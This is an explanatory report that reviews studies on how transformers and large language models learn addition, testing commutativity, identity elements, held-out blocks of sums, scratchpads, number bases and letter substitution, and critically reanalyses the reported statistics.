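The experiment separately tests the identity element, which changes nothing when combined with other elements, like 0 in addition. The training data contain an equation with five numbers, such as 5 ⊕ 6 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 4 ⊕ 4 = r₆, and the test inserts a 0 at each possible place, as in 5 ⊕ 6 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 4 ⊕ 4. The other numbers keep their order, so the model can pass this test without having learned anything about reordering. It learns what 0 does from other training equations, which appear both with and without the 0.

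The control operations are useful here too, because a model that deleted every 0 would give wrong answers on some of them. For example, 4 ⊖ 3 ⊖ 5 ⊖ 3 ⊖ 1 is 3, but 4 ⊖ 3 ⊖ 0 ⊖ 5 ⊖ 3 ⊖ 1 is 4.

The model learned the identity element easily, whereas Kvinge and colleagues found no sign that networks combining two elements at a time had learned it. Their networks' accuracy on questions involving the identity rose in step with accuracy on all other questions. When they kept some elements out of the training inputs, no network could reliably predict that combining such an element with the identity returns the same element. This second test may be too strict, because the elements are arbitrary symbols and a network has no obvious way to match an input symbol it has never received to the corresponding output. With ⊕, the model had trained on every element and on the exact five-number equation, and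 only had to learn to skip a token.

### How many equations the model needed

The training set has K equations for each of four tasks: reordering with +, reordering with ⊕, inserting 0 with +, and inserting 0 with ⊕. It also has 2 × K equations for each of the three control operations, which makes 10 × K in total. The researchers varied K from 100 to 30,000 and tested every model on a set built the same way with K = 1,000.

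The model learned to return the first or last number from relatively few examples, reaching 99% test accuracy. Accuracy on ⊖ and on both identity tasks reached about 100% at around K = 1,000. Reordering was by far the hardest task. With seven elements and K = 3,000, the model got all its training equations right but did not reach high accuracy on new orderings. It needed K between 10,000 and 20,000 to pass 99%, or 100,000 to 200,000 training equations across all tasks.

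The researchers measured these accuracies once they had levelled off. Some networks stay on a plateau for a long time before grokking, so longer training might have reduced the amount of data required. Still, the late appearance of order-independence is consistent with the result of the abelian test, which Tan and Huang's network did not pass until it grokked.

The researchers ran the experiment with 7, 11 and 13 elements but give a single range for all three, 10,000 to 20,000 training equations. They argue that this is still "much smaller" than the number of possible inputs, but whether that is true depends on the number of elements. The table below leaves out 0, as the reordering test does, and assumes that the training equations are all different.

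| Elements | Possible orderings | Unordered collections | Share of orderings covered by 10,000 to 20,000 equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 46,656 | 462 | 21 to 43% |
| 11 | 1,000,000 | 5,005 | 1 to 2% |
| 13 | 2,985,984 | 12,376 | 0.3 to 0.7% |

The claim is fair for 11 and 13 elements but not for seven, where the training data had an average of 22 to 43 equations for each collection, enough to cover up to two-fifths of all orderings.

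Even so, memorising two-fifths of the orderings would not answer any test question, because all the tested orderings come from the other three-fifths. The high coverage therefore doesn't undermine the finding that the model learned order-independence, though it does show that the model learned it slowly. A person who knew that ⊕ ignores order would need one equation per collection, or 462 in all.

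### Did the model add?

For +, unlike ⊕, the model could have calculated the answer to a reordered question. The researchers found that it did no better on + than on ⊕ and concluded that it was relying on order-independence in both cases. This is reasonable, since a model that had learned to add would not need to have trained on the same numbers in another order. A more direct test would be to ask for sums of collections of numbers that did not appear in the training data in any order. Only a model that had learned to add could answer these without guessing.

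The researchers go too far in also suggesting that language models cannot learn to calculate with numbers unless the input states their numerical values. The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied learned to add 113 arbitrary symbols by rotation. Those networks combined two numbers rather than six, and the longer sums may have been too hard to learn from the available data, but the lack of stated values can't be the whole explanation.

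### Weights that ignore order

The researchers also set out to prove, by choosing the weights by hand, that a transformer can ignore order for some operations and take it into account for others. Each embedding has two parts, w for the symbol and p for its position. The attention gives every token the same weight, so the last token receives the average of the embeddings. For the + sign, they set the position part to minus infinity (in practice, the lowest number the computer can store). This outweighs every other position value in the average and leaves only the total of the symbol parts, which is the same in any order.

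With any other operation sign, the position values remain finite, and the researchers state that the order then makes a difference. But the weights they give do not achieve this. For two numbers a and b, leaving out the operation sign and the division, the totals are

a first: (w_a + w_b, p₁ + p₂)

b first: (w_b + w_a, p₁ + p₂).

These are identical because the construction adds up the symbols and the positions separately, which discards the information about which symbol was in which position. It proves that a transformer can ignore order, but not that it can do so for + alone. To also compute operations where order matters, the network would have to combine each symbol with its position before averaging, or attend to some positions more than others. For ◁, for example, it could attend only to the first number.

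The construction for the identity element works somewhat better. It stores 0 in a separate part of the embedding, which the + sign suppresses with minus infinity. Other signs leave that part intact, so the network can detect that the input contains a 0. But it can't detect the 0's position, which it needs to compute ⊖.

Even a complete proof would show only that suitable weights exist. Training may find other weights that work, or none. At K = 3,000, for example, the model had the same architecture as the successful ones, so weights that ignore order for ⊕ existed, but training produced a model that fitted its examples without learning to reorder them. The successful models show that training can find weights that treat + and ⊕ differently from the control operations, though these may not be the ones in the construction.

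The researchers compared the trained models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, for different orderings of the same inputs. With more training data, these states varied less for + than for the control operations. We would expect this from a model that ignores order for +, but it is weak evidence about how the models compute their answers. The later layers have to represent the answer, and reordering the inputs changes the answer for the control operations but not for +.

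Kvinge and colleagues found that in their networks for modular addition, the hidden states for a + b and b + a were more alike than those for unrelated sums with the same result, so the shared result alone does not explain the similarity.

### Two operands and pretrained models

The experiment with ⊕ used GPT-2's architecture but not the pretrained model, and its extension to larger models is a hypothesis. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn from examples that the order of an operation's inputs doesn't matter, and can apply this to results it has no way of calculating. It doesn't show that existing language models add this way. A pretrained model may have learned to add by another method, or its training data may have included the same sum in both orders.

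Order-independence is also much less useful with two numbers than with six. In the smallest version, which has six non-zero elements, it reduces the number of six-number questions about a hundredfold, from 46,656 to 462, but the number of two-number questions only from 36 to 21. A learner that relied on it for ordinary addition would still have to memorise more than half the table.

Evidence from two-number sums is also more mixed. Kvinge and colleagues trained five transformers on addition modulo 100, leaving one number out of the training inputs, then tested them on sums that included it. The networks gave the same answer to both orders of a sum more often than the 1% expected from independent guesses, but agreement fell early and never recovered. A network that favoured a few answers would also exceed 1%. From all their tests, the researchers concluded that the networks seem to learn some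 notion of commutativity, but not a robust one.

Transformers do use order-independence in another task where memorised sums are useless. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) gave each symbol a new meaning in every sequence, so a network could infer that meaning only from the sequence's other equations. The transformers reached nearly perfect accuracy and also handled groups that were absent from training. One mechanism they learned was "commutative copying", in which a dedicated attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, copies the answer. Another recognised equations containing the identity element. Todd and colleagues conclude that the strategies a transformer learns depend on the structure of the task. A model trained on ordinary numbers with fixed meanings may therefore not use the same strategies.

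## Removing a block of sums from the training data

Hu and colleagues tested whether a model relies on neighbouring sums by removing blocks of them from the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on an addition table for the numbers 0 to 99, leaving out every sum in which both numbers lay between 40 and 60, and then asked it for the missing sums.

### Case-based reasoning and unit rules

Hu and colleagues call a model's reasoning case-based if removing certain training examples makes it fail on certain questions. They call it rule-based if accuracy does not depend on how the data are split between training and test, provided that the training set still contains what a learner needs, such as every symbol in the test. Both terms describe behaviour, so a case-based model need not look anything up.

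Even a rule relies on some memorised facts. Working out 42 + 57 digit by digit requires knowing that 2 + 7 = 9 and 4 + 5 = 9. Hu and colleagues call such facts unit rules. Column addition needs 200 of them, two for each of the 100 pairs of digits, one with a carry and one without. For a model that only memorises, the unit rules are the sums themselves. Reasoning counts as rule-based if its unit rules are finite in number and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover them. This is partly a matter of degree, since a table of 10,000 sums is also finite, but reasoning that needs only 200 facts to add numbers of any length is clearly rule-based.

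A model that succeeds after a block of sums is removed may still depend on other examples left in the training data, so no single split can show that it learned the rule.

### The hole

Hu and colleagues ran the test on five tasks, each with two input numbers.

| Task | Correct answer | Same answer after a swap? |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 0 to 99 | a + b | yes |
| Modular addition, 0 to 112 | a + b modulo 113 | yes |
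| Base-9 addition | a + b, all written in base 9 | yes |
| Linear regression | a + 2b + 3 | only if a = b |
| Chickens and rabbits | how many of each, given a legs and b heads | no |

On random splits, with 70% of the data in training, the models reached 100% on every task. The block in which both numbers run from 40 to 60 contains 21 × 21 = 441 of the 10,000 sums, so removing it leaves far more training data than the random split did. Every number still appears in training. For example, 47 is still paired with every number below 40 or above 60. Yet within the block, GPT-2 could answer only the questions near the edge. Its accuracy collapsed in the middle, leaving what Hu and colleagues call a hole.

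GPT-2's errors on the removed sums are surprising even for a learner that only interpolates. With one number kept at 50, the nearest training sums on either side of 50 + 50 are 39 + 50 = 89 and 61 + 50 = 111, and their midpoint is 100, the right answer. Because addition is linear, a learner that treated the numbers as quantities could have filled the gap by interpolating between these sums. GPT-2 seems to have relied on training sums much closer to the one it was solving.

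Several checks suggest that the hole is unlikely to be an artifact of the training setup. It remained when Hu and colleagues repeated some training examples so that all numbers and digits were equally frequent. It also appeared in a GPT-2 trained from scratch on base-9 addition, and in GPT-2-medium, which has nearly three times as many weights. It was visible after about four passes through the training data, as soon as the model had learned the task.

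GPT-2 scored 100% on a removed block of 11 × 11 sums, but its accuracy fell as the block grew. Holes also appeared with more training data, when the numbers ran up to 199 or 499. However, Hu and colleagues enlarged the block in proportion, so with numbers up to 499 the middle of the block was about 50 away from the nearest training sums instead of about 10. It is therefore unclear whether a larger table would help a model cross a gap of the same width.

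Missing digit pairs could also explain the hole. The block from 40 to 60 removed every sum in which both tens digits are 4 or 5, so a model that learned a separate table of digit sums for each column would never have seen 4 + 4 in the tens column. The smaller block, from 45 to 55, left some of these sums in training, such as 44 + 46, and the hole disappeared. Missing neighbours and missing digit pairs would therefore both explain the effect of block size. GPT-2's success near the edge of the larger block favours the neighbour explanation, because a sum like 41 + 42 also requires 4 + 4 in the tens column, which was missing from training.

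### Whether a swap could fill the block

The block from 40 to 60 removes every sum along with its reverse, such as 47 + 48 and 48 + 47. A model that could only swap the two numbers would therefore have no training example to use, so GPT-2's results on this block don't show whether it knew that order doesn't matter.

Removing a block away from the diagonal would test this. Suppose an experimenter removes the sums in which the first number is from 20 to 40 and the second is from 60 to 80. The training data then lack 27 + 68 but still contain 68 + 27, so a model that swaps the two numbers could fill in all 441 missing sums. In the linear regression task, swapping would give wrong answers, because a + 2b + 3 is 166 for (27, 68) and 125 for (68, 27). A model that relies on swapping should therefore fail on the removed block in regression but not in addition.

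For each task, Hu and colleagues centred the removed blocks on three random points, with side lengths between 20 and 40, and found holes in GPT-2's accuracy wherever the blocks lay. They do not list the centres or compare the blocks with their mirror images, which contain the same sums with the two numbers swapped. If blocks of this size are placed at random inside the table, roughly a third of them do not overlap their mirror images at all, and the three commutative tasks had nine blocks in total. So GPT-2 very probably failed on some sums even though it had trained on the swapped versions. This is an inference from the design, and Hu and colleagues do not draw it.

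### Modular addition in a grokking setting

The clock and pizza networks described earlier learned modular addition from random splits. A network with a complete clock should also fill in a missing block, because it can learn the angle for each number from the remaining sums. Hu and colleagues tested this using Zhong and colleagues' settings for addition modulo 59. They removed a block of 17 × 17 pairs around (29, 29), about 8% of the table, and trained five one-layer transformers for 20,000 epochs. Accuracy on the block rose after the networks had fitted their training data, but they still got parts of the block wrong.

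They conclude that even networks that grok may depend on having seen similar cases. This result is harder to interpret than the others because they did not look inside the networks. The circles may never have formed properly, or they may have formed alongside a memorised solution that still determined the answers in the middle of the block. Longer training might also have corrected the errors there, since the delay before grokking varied widely in Manir and Rupa's experiments.

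### Larger models

With Llama-2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, the result depended on what the model had learned before. Hu and colleagues first trained the architecture from scratch on base-9 addition, with the usual block removed. It scored 30.2% on the removed sums, against 92% on a random split. They then extended the table to the numbers 0 to 699 and removed a block of 141 × 141 sums. The model again failed on many of them. It usually failed when both numbers began with 4. It correctly gave 788 for 400 + 388, but it gave 500 for 400 + 400, 501 for 400 + 401 and 502 for 400 + 402.

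Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to reliance on closely related cases, but the digit-pair explanation fits them better. In base 9, 388 and 400 are consecutive, so the two sums are next to each other in the block and almost equally far from the training data. They differ in their leading digits. The block runs from 341 to 516 in base 9, so it contains every sum of two numbers with a leading 4, but training still includes sums of a number with a leading 4 and one with a leading 3, such as 400 + 330. The model had seen 4 + 4 = 8 many times in the other columns but did not apply it to the leading digits.

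When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B instead, there was no clear hole, and errors ran in diagonal bands through both the training and test regions. They warn that this doesn't make the model rule-based. On numbers longer than those it had trained on, its accuracy fell to 91.9% at four digits, 74.1% at five and 51.5% at six. The hole also came back when they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 (in base 9) became B + I = BA. A model that had learned the rule from the examples should have done equally well with either set of symbols. Pretraining had apparently taught the model about ordinary digits but not how to extract such rules in general.

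The strongest model tested was OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The block removed from its training data covered 301 × 301 sums, or 18.5% of the table, and it answered 97.5% of the sampled questions correctly, compared with 99.98% on a random split. Hu and colleagues found that the errors clustered in a small area and count this as case-based reasoning too. That reading is strained, because about two-thirds of the sums in the block combine leading digits that never occurred together in training, and even if all the errors fell among those, the model got about 96% of them right. The errors show some dependence on the missing examples, but much less than GPT-2's.

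Hu and colleagues found more dependence on similar cases when GPT-3.5 learned from examples in a prompt. They gave it ten worked examples of three-digit addition in base 9, which it could rarely do without help. Five examples were random, and five differed from the question in only one digit position. In all 14 tests, the similar examples contributed more to the improvement than the random ones. But the researchers had chosen those 14 questions because the examples helped a lot with them, so the result may not hold for other questions.

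### Scratchpads and the missing step in 47 + 48

A scratchpad might be expected to remove the need for neighbours, because it breaks a sum into steps that occur in many other sums. Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out the digits of each column, the carry from the previous column and the result. For 47 + 48 it should write

7 + 8 + 0 = 5, carry 1

4 + 4 + 1 = 9, carry 0

and then the answer, 95. This greatly improved accuracy on blocks of 21 × 21 and larger. The hole in the middle gave way to triangular holes, in which accuracy was close to zero. One of the triangles contains 47 + 48 but not 42 + 43. Another contains 57 + 58.

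The triangles arise because the training data lack four of the 200 column steps: 4 + 4 + 1, 4 + 5 + 1, 5 + 4 + 1 and 5 + 5 + 1. In a table of two-digit numbers, a carry can only enter the tens column, so 4 + 4 + 1 occurs only in sums of two numbers in the forties, and the block removed all of those. The sum 42 + 43 needs only 4 + 4 + 0, which the training data include in the units column of sums such as 14 + 24.

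The other 196 steps determine these four only if the learner uses patterns across steps. A learner that stores each step as a separate fact has no way to work out 4 + 4 + 1. But for the other 96 pairs of digits, changing the last number from 0 to 1 always raises the total by one, and the training data contain 4 + 4 + 0 = 8. They also contain 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, which occurs in 37 + 48, and raising the first number by one likewise raises the total by one. A child who had noticed either pattern would write 9. GPT-2 had evidently learned the steps as strings, without learning that the third number should be added.

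Hu and colleagues conclude that the scratchpad does not produce rule-based reasoning, because the model repeats unit rules it has seen and cannot supply new ones. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition. A model that succeeds whenever it has seen the necessary steps, and needs only 200 of them, is rule-based by that definition, because it has a finite set of unit rules that a modest training set can cover. The experimenters removed four of those rules. More precisely, GPT-2 learned a procedure made up of memorised steps but did not generalise to steps it had not seen.

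Missing steps can't explain everything, however. Removing the block from 45 to 55 leaves all 200 steps in the training data, and there the models with a scratchpad did worse than those that answered directly.

### Fine-tuning on the rule itself

Hu and colleagues suspected that a scratchpad fails because it shows the steps without the reasons for them. Their method, rule-following fine-tuning, puts the rule into the prompt as a short Python program for column addition. The program takes the last digit off each number, adds the two digits and the carry, puts the last digit of the total at the front of the result, updates the carry, and repeats until no digits remain. They trained the model to quote each line of the program when applying it and to write out the new value of every variable.

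The training numbers had one to five digits, and the test numbers were longer. Llama-2-7B, with at least 150,000 training sums, reached about 90% on nine-digit addition (the paper gives both 91.1% and 90.1%), compared with less than 40% for a scratchpad. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 training sums to stay above 95% at 12 digits. Most of the remaining errors came from copying. The models chose the right line of the program but sometimes dropped two digits from a list when they should have dropped one.

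Removing the program from the prompt made little difference, and sometimes helped, as long as the model still quoted the program's lines in its answer. Accuracy fell most when the model no longer quoted them. Training the model to go through the rule line by line therefore mattered more than stating the rule in the prompt.

These results do not show that the method would have enabled a model to solve sums removed from its training data. Llama's training data included so many random sums of up to five digits that it would have contained all 200 column steps many times. The test measured whether the model could repeat known steps more times, not whether it could carry out a step it had never seen. Neither model had to discover the rule, because Hu and colleagues provided it. *Beyond Single-Task* (2025) points out another limitation, that the method requires separate fine-tuning for every task.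 Its variant first trains a model on many rule-following tasks, after which a new task needs only a small dataset or a few examples in the prompt.

### A larger block of binary sums

Removing a much larger block lowered accuracy far less in *Arithmetic with Language Models* (Maltoni and Ferrara, 2023). Maltoni and Ferrara trained a small transformer from scratch to add numbers from 0 to 127, written in binary with the lowest digit first. They left out all sums of two numbers from 32 to 95, a quarter of the 16,384 possible sums. The network still answered 93.7% of these missing sums correctly, averaged over five runs. A second, smaller network modelled on GPT reached 82.0%. Both scored 100% when the same number of sums was left out at random.

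This block is also symmetric, so swapping cannot have produced the 93.7%. The binary format probably helped. Column addition in binary has only eight unit rules, one for each combination of two digits and a carry. The training data still contains every rule that can apply in each column, four in the lowest, where no carry comes in, and eight in each of the others. For example, numbers from 96 to 127 lie outside the block and have a 1 in both of the top two columns. The data therefore included every step needed to learn column addition, whereas removing the block from 40 to 60 leaves out four. But a network that added column by column should then score 100%, so the errors suggest that these networks were doing something less exact.

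Maltoni and Ferrara propose that the network converts the digits to quantities, adds them approximately, as a curve-fitting program would, and converts the result back to digits. To test this, they held out a different quarter of the table, consisting of the sums whose written digits were most similar to those of one chosen sum. These sums vary widely in value. The network scored 100% on them, and Maltoni and Ferrara conclude that its performance depends on closeness in value rather than similarity of written digits.

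The 100% score could also be explained by swapping the two numbers in a sum. The numbers in the chosen sum, 1010101 and 0101010, differ in every digit, so if a sum differs from the chosen one in d of the 14 digits, its swapped version differs in 14 − d. Every held-out sum differs in at most six digits, so its swapped version differs in at least eight and remains in the training data. A learner that had memorised the training sums and could swap them would also have scored 100%. The square block doesn't have this flaw, so the 93.7% is the more informative result.

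Two further experiments bear on whether the network memorised its training sums. When Maltoni and Ferrara replaced the answers with random ones, the network needed about 1,000 epochs to memorise 87.8% of them, but it had learned real addition in fewer than 50. They also erased information about the size of the sum from one of the network's middle layers. Accuracy fell from 100% to 0.13%, while erasing the same amount of other information did no harm. The network therefore needs information about the sum's size, but this doesn't show how it adds, because the value of a binary number is a weighted sum of its digits and a network that had worked out the digits column by column could contain the same information.

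### A rerun with periodic functions built in

*FANformer* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the same block test on modular addition and linear regression with OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights. After 500 epochs of fine-tuning, OLMo's accuracy was nearly perfect on the training data and close to zero in the middle of the removed block. This confirms that the failure also occurs in a newer and larger pretrained model than GPT-2.

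Dong and colleagues compared OLMo with FANformer, a model of the same size whose attention layers also receive sines and cosines of their inputs. FANformer showed no obvious hole on either task, which they take as a sign that it has a stronger tendency to learn underlying rules. For modular addition, the advantage comes partly from the architecture, since the clock computes its answers from sines and cosines. That explanation works less well for a + 2b + 3, which does not repeat. OLMo was also pretrained on about twice as much text, so the sines and cosines may not be the only cause of the difference. The result does show that the hole depends on the design of the network as well as on the missing data.

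### A missing entry that the other data determine

In the block test, no training answer depends on 47 + 48, so getting that sum wrong doesn't affect the training loss. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) designed a task in which such mistakes do affect it. The network predicts a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes step by step. A cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. This rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells. Gray hid one entry by never grading the network's predictions where that pattern occurred.

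The pattern 111 gives 1, but the three patterns that differ from it in one cell, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0. A learner that copies from the nearest examples will therefore get the hidden entry wrong. But the network had to predict four steps in a row, and a wrong value at a hidden position caused errors in later cells that did count. Gray checked that two steps are enough to determine the hidden entry, while one step gives no information about it.

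Small transformers sometimes found the missing entry, succeeding in 8 of 80 runs with 50 epochs of training and in 47 of 60 longer runs on patterns they had failed on at first. On a rule with 32 entries, eight of them hidden, all ten runs succeeded when the network predicted several steps, and none did when it predicted only one. Transformers can therefore do more than answer from similar examples. But training indirectly corrected Gray's networks whenever they got the hidden entry wrong. GPT-2 received no such correction for 47 + 48, so it would have had to learn the simpler rule without being penalised for the alternative.

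## Asking language models for A + B and for B + A

Outsiders can't remove sums from the training data of a finished commercial model, as Hu and colleagues could with their fine-tuning data, but they can change how they ask for a sum. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked twelve leading language models for sums in both orders, with numbers of different lengths, and with letters in place of digits. They concluded that the models add by matching patterns and have not learned the rule.

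### 50,000 swapped pairs

The test contains 100,000 additions, which form 50,000 swapped pairs. It covers every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and a sample of longer ones, up to 2⁶⁴, which has 20 digits. Yan and colleagues prompted each model to think step by step before answering. For most models, they collected ten answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At 0 it always picks the highest-scoring token, and at 0.7 it sometimes picks a lower-scoring one.

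In this study, a violation of commutativity is a pair in which the model gets one order right and the other wrong. Two different wrong answers don't count, so this measure differs from the symmetric consistency that Kvinge and colleagues measured. The published table gives violations for seven models at different temperatures and thresholds. The strictest threshold requires the violation to appear in all ten answers.

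Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion weights, violated commutativity in 26.6% of cases at temperature 0 (13,324 pairs), which is more than the "up to 20%" in the paper's abstract. The 20% figure and a rate of 8.48% that the paper gives elsewhere are each close to an average for three small models with seven or eight billion weights, so neither describes all twelve models.

### How many violations chance would produce

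Any model that makes mistakes will sometimes get one order right and the other wrong. Suppose it answers a share p of all questions correctly and its errors in the two orders are independent. Then it gets A + B right and B + A wrong in a share p(1 − p) of the pairs. The opposite combination is equally common, so a share 2p(1 − p) of the pairs contain a violation.

Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, answered 83.0% of the questions correctly. The formula gives 0.83 × 0.17, or 14.1%, for one direction and 28.2% for both. The model had 7,442 violations, or 14.9%.

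| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 83.0% | 43.3% |
| Expected violations, one direction | 14.1% | 24.6% |
| Expected violations, both directions | 28.2% | 49.1% |
| Observed violations | 14.9% | 26.6% |

The paper gives two definitions of a violation. The table's caption includes only pairs where the model gets A + B right and B + A wrong, while the text also includes the reverse.

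If the caption is correct, there are slightly more violations than unrelated errors would produce. Knowing that the model got 27 + 58 right would then barely help us predict whether it gets 58 + 27 right. If the text is correct, there are only about half as many violations as unrelated errors would produce, so the model tends to get both orders right or both wrong. For Qwen, both answers would be wrong in about 9.6% of pairs. When one order was wrong, the other would also be wrong 56% of the time, compared with 17% if the errors were unrelated.

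The baseline also needs a correction for length, because long sums are harder in both orders. If a model gets all the short sums right and 60% of the long ones, the expected rate of violations in one direction is zero for short sums and 24% for long ones. With equal numbers of each, that averages 12%, but the simple formula predicts 16% because it uses only the overall accuracy of 80%. In general, the average of p(1 − p) equals the simple baseline minus the variance of p, the average squared distance of p from its mean.

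Qwen's accuracy fell from 99.3% for numbers with one to three digits to 56.4% for numbers with 18 to 20 digits. If Yan and colleagues' six length groups were the same size, this variation would lower the baseline by about two percentage points, to roughly 12% for one direction and 24% for both. Other differences in difficulty, such as the number of carries, would lower it further.

This makes the caption's definition harder to accept, since the observed 14.9% would then be clearly above chance. Llama's 26.6% is even harder to explain under that definition. If the model were equally accurate in both orders, unrelated errors would produce violations in one direction at a rate of p(1 − p), which can't exceed 25%. The caption's definition would therefore require either that one order was systematically easier or that an error in one order made an error in the other less likely. Counting violations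 in both directions is more plausible because it requires neither assumption. The comparison is approximate because the accuracies come from answers at temperature 0.7 and these violations from answers at temperature 0.

Yan and colleagues take the violations as a sign that the model has memorised patterns that depend on the order of the numbers. The more plausible reading of the counts doesn't support this, because the model fails on both orders of a sum more often than chance predicts. These joint failures don't show that the model uses commutativity, either. Both orders would be equally hard for a system that adds column by column, because they have the same digits in each column and the same carries.

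### A column adder that makes slips

A model could learn the rule for addition and still sometimes apply it incorrectly. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found mistakes of this kind when they gave seven model configurations, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 10,000 sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits and asked for just the answers. Many mistakes occurred at what they call close carries, where a column adds up to 9 and the model wrongly carries a 1, or adds up to 10 and the model fails to carry.

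For several models, these mistakes looked largely independent. If a model makes a mistake with probability q at each close carry, it gets a sum with n close carries right with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. About a fifth of all columns involve a close carry, so a 20-digit sum has about four. With a 5% chance of a mistake at each, accuracy would be 0.95⁴, or 81.5%. Since both orders have the same four close carries, the model would get exactly one order right in 2 × 0.815 × 0.185, or about 30%, of the pairs. A model that adds column by column but makes random mistakes would therefore have a high violation rate without having memorised any sums.

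At temperature 0 the software makes no random choices, so if a model gives different answers to A + B and B + A, the order of the numbers affected its output. A network that summed its inputs would always give the same answer to both. But the cause could be an error that depends on small details of the text, rather than a memorised answer for one order.

### Violations that repeat ten times

Asking each question ten times helps separate random slips from stable failures. The preprint of the study, *Do PhD-level LLMs Truly Grasp Elementary Addition?* (2025), counts pairs in which a violation was consistent across all ten evaluations. The last column below is based on the assumption that these counts, like those in the published version, are out of 50,000 pairs.

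| Model | Accuracy | Violations in all ten answers | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 1,771 | 3.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 83.7% | 1,086 | 2.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.3% | 801 | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 69.2% | 432 | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 87.5% | 278 | 0.6% |

In these pairs, Llama 3.3 70B reliably solved the sum in one order and reliably failed it in the other. Random sampling can't explain this. If the model had a 79.6% chance of answering any question correctly each time, we would expect far fewer than one such pair in 50,000. These pairs are much better evidence of order-dependence than the 20% figure, but they are only a small share of the total.

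It still doesn't show that swapping is especially disruptive. A model may get some questions wrong every time for reasons unrelated to order. If a model got 60% of the questions right every time and 3% wrong every time, and its results for the two orders were independent, 3.6% of the pairs would contain a repeated violation. A useful control would make a different small change to the question, such as rewording it, and count how often a stable right answer became a stable wrong one.

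The number of repeated violations also depends on how stable a model's answers are. Llama 3.3 70B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B but had four times as many repeated violations. For the Llama models with eight billion weights, violations in all ten answers almost disappeared at a temperature of 0.7, even though Llama 3.1 8B had the 26.6% rate at temperature 0. Many of its violations therefore probably occurred when a right and a wrong token were almost equally likely. Memorised sums that worked in only one order should have given more stable results.

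More recent work confirms that accuracy alone can hide this difference. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reasoning models (models trained to write out long intermediate reasoning) on sums and products in bases 7 and 10, with 32 attempts at each problem. Models with similar accuracy on the first attempt differed greatly in how many problems they solved at least once. For example, a model with a 50% chance of solving each problem will solve nearly all of them within 32 attempts, but a model that solves the same half every time will make no further progress.

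### Addition in unfamiliar bases

Swapping A and B leaves the digits familiar, but an older test changes the number base, so the usual answer is often wrong. In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and 47 + 48 makes 106 rather than 95. Column addition works the same way, except that a column carries when it reaches 9 instead of 10. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Reasoning or Reciting?* that a model with a general method should do about equally well in every base.

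They asked four models to add two-digit numbers in five bases. To check whether a model understood the base, they also asked it for the number that comes after a given one. The table shows the results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the strongest of the four.

| Base | Next number | Sum, direct answer | Sum, step by step | Step by step with 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
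| 9 | 90.0% | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

A model that added in base 10 despite the instruction would still correctly answer every base-9 sum that needs no carry. Such sums make up about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 9. Claude 1.3 scored only 0.2% in base 9 when it answered directly, so the test probably contained few sums without a carry.

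GPT-4 did better at addition in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. This suggests that its ability depended on how often each base appeared in its training data. The gap between common and rare bases grew with longer numbers. When GPT-4 worked step by step without examples, its accuracy on four-digit sums was 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9.

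Wu and colleagues describe reasoning and reciting as ends of a continuum, and do not conclude that the model could only recite. Models that did better in base 10 also tended to do better in other bases, which suggests some shared ability. The worked examples in the last column support this view. Sixteen examples can't cover the thousands of two-digit sums in base 9, yet they raised GPT-4's accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4%. The model must already have had most of the procedure and needed help applying it in base 9. The remaining gap of about 11 points is still hard to reconcile with a fully general method.

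Wu and colleagues acknowledge that other bases may be harder. Base 11 has an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are longer on average. They also suggest that people who know how to add might do worse in an unfamiliar base when rushed, but would manage if they had time to check their answers. This idea draws on the distinction in linguistics between competence (what someone can do in principle) and performance (what they actually do). By this report's strict definition of a rule, any wrong answer shows that the system as a whole does not follow the rule, but the system may still contain a correct procedure that it sometimes carries out badly.

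*Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) tested later models on a related task, number puzzles in several bases, including unusual ones. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, solved every puzzle, even when random tokens replaced the letters that stood for unknown values.

### Letters in place of digits

Yan and colleagues kept base 10 and replaced the ten digits with other symbols. In their sample prompt, the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c stand for 0 to 9. The sum 1996 + 126 = 2122 becomes

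dcce + dae = adaa.

The prompt contains an addition table for single letters, instructions for aligning the numbers and carrying, and two worked examples, so the model doesn't need to work out the code. The table gives each pair of letters in only one order, which leaves out 45 of the 100 ordered pairs. A model that needs a + c has to look up c + a, so commutativity is part of this test too.

Accuracy was much lower than with digits. The scores below date from 2025 and cover models released in 2024 and early 2025.

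| Model | Digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.81% | 7.51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.92% | 16.14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.10% | 9.25% |
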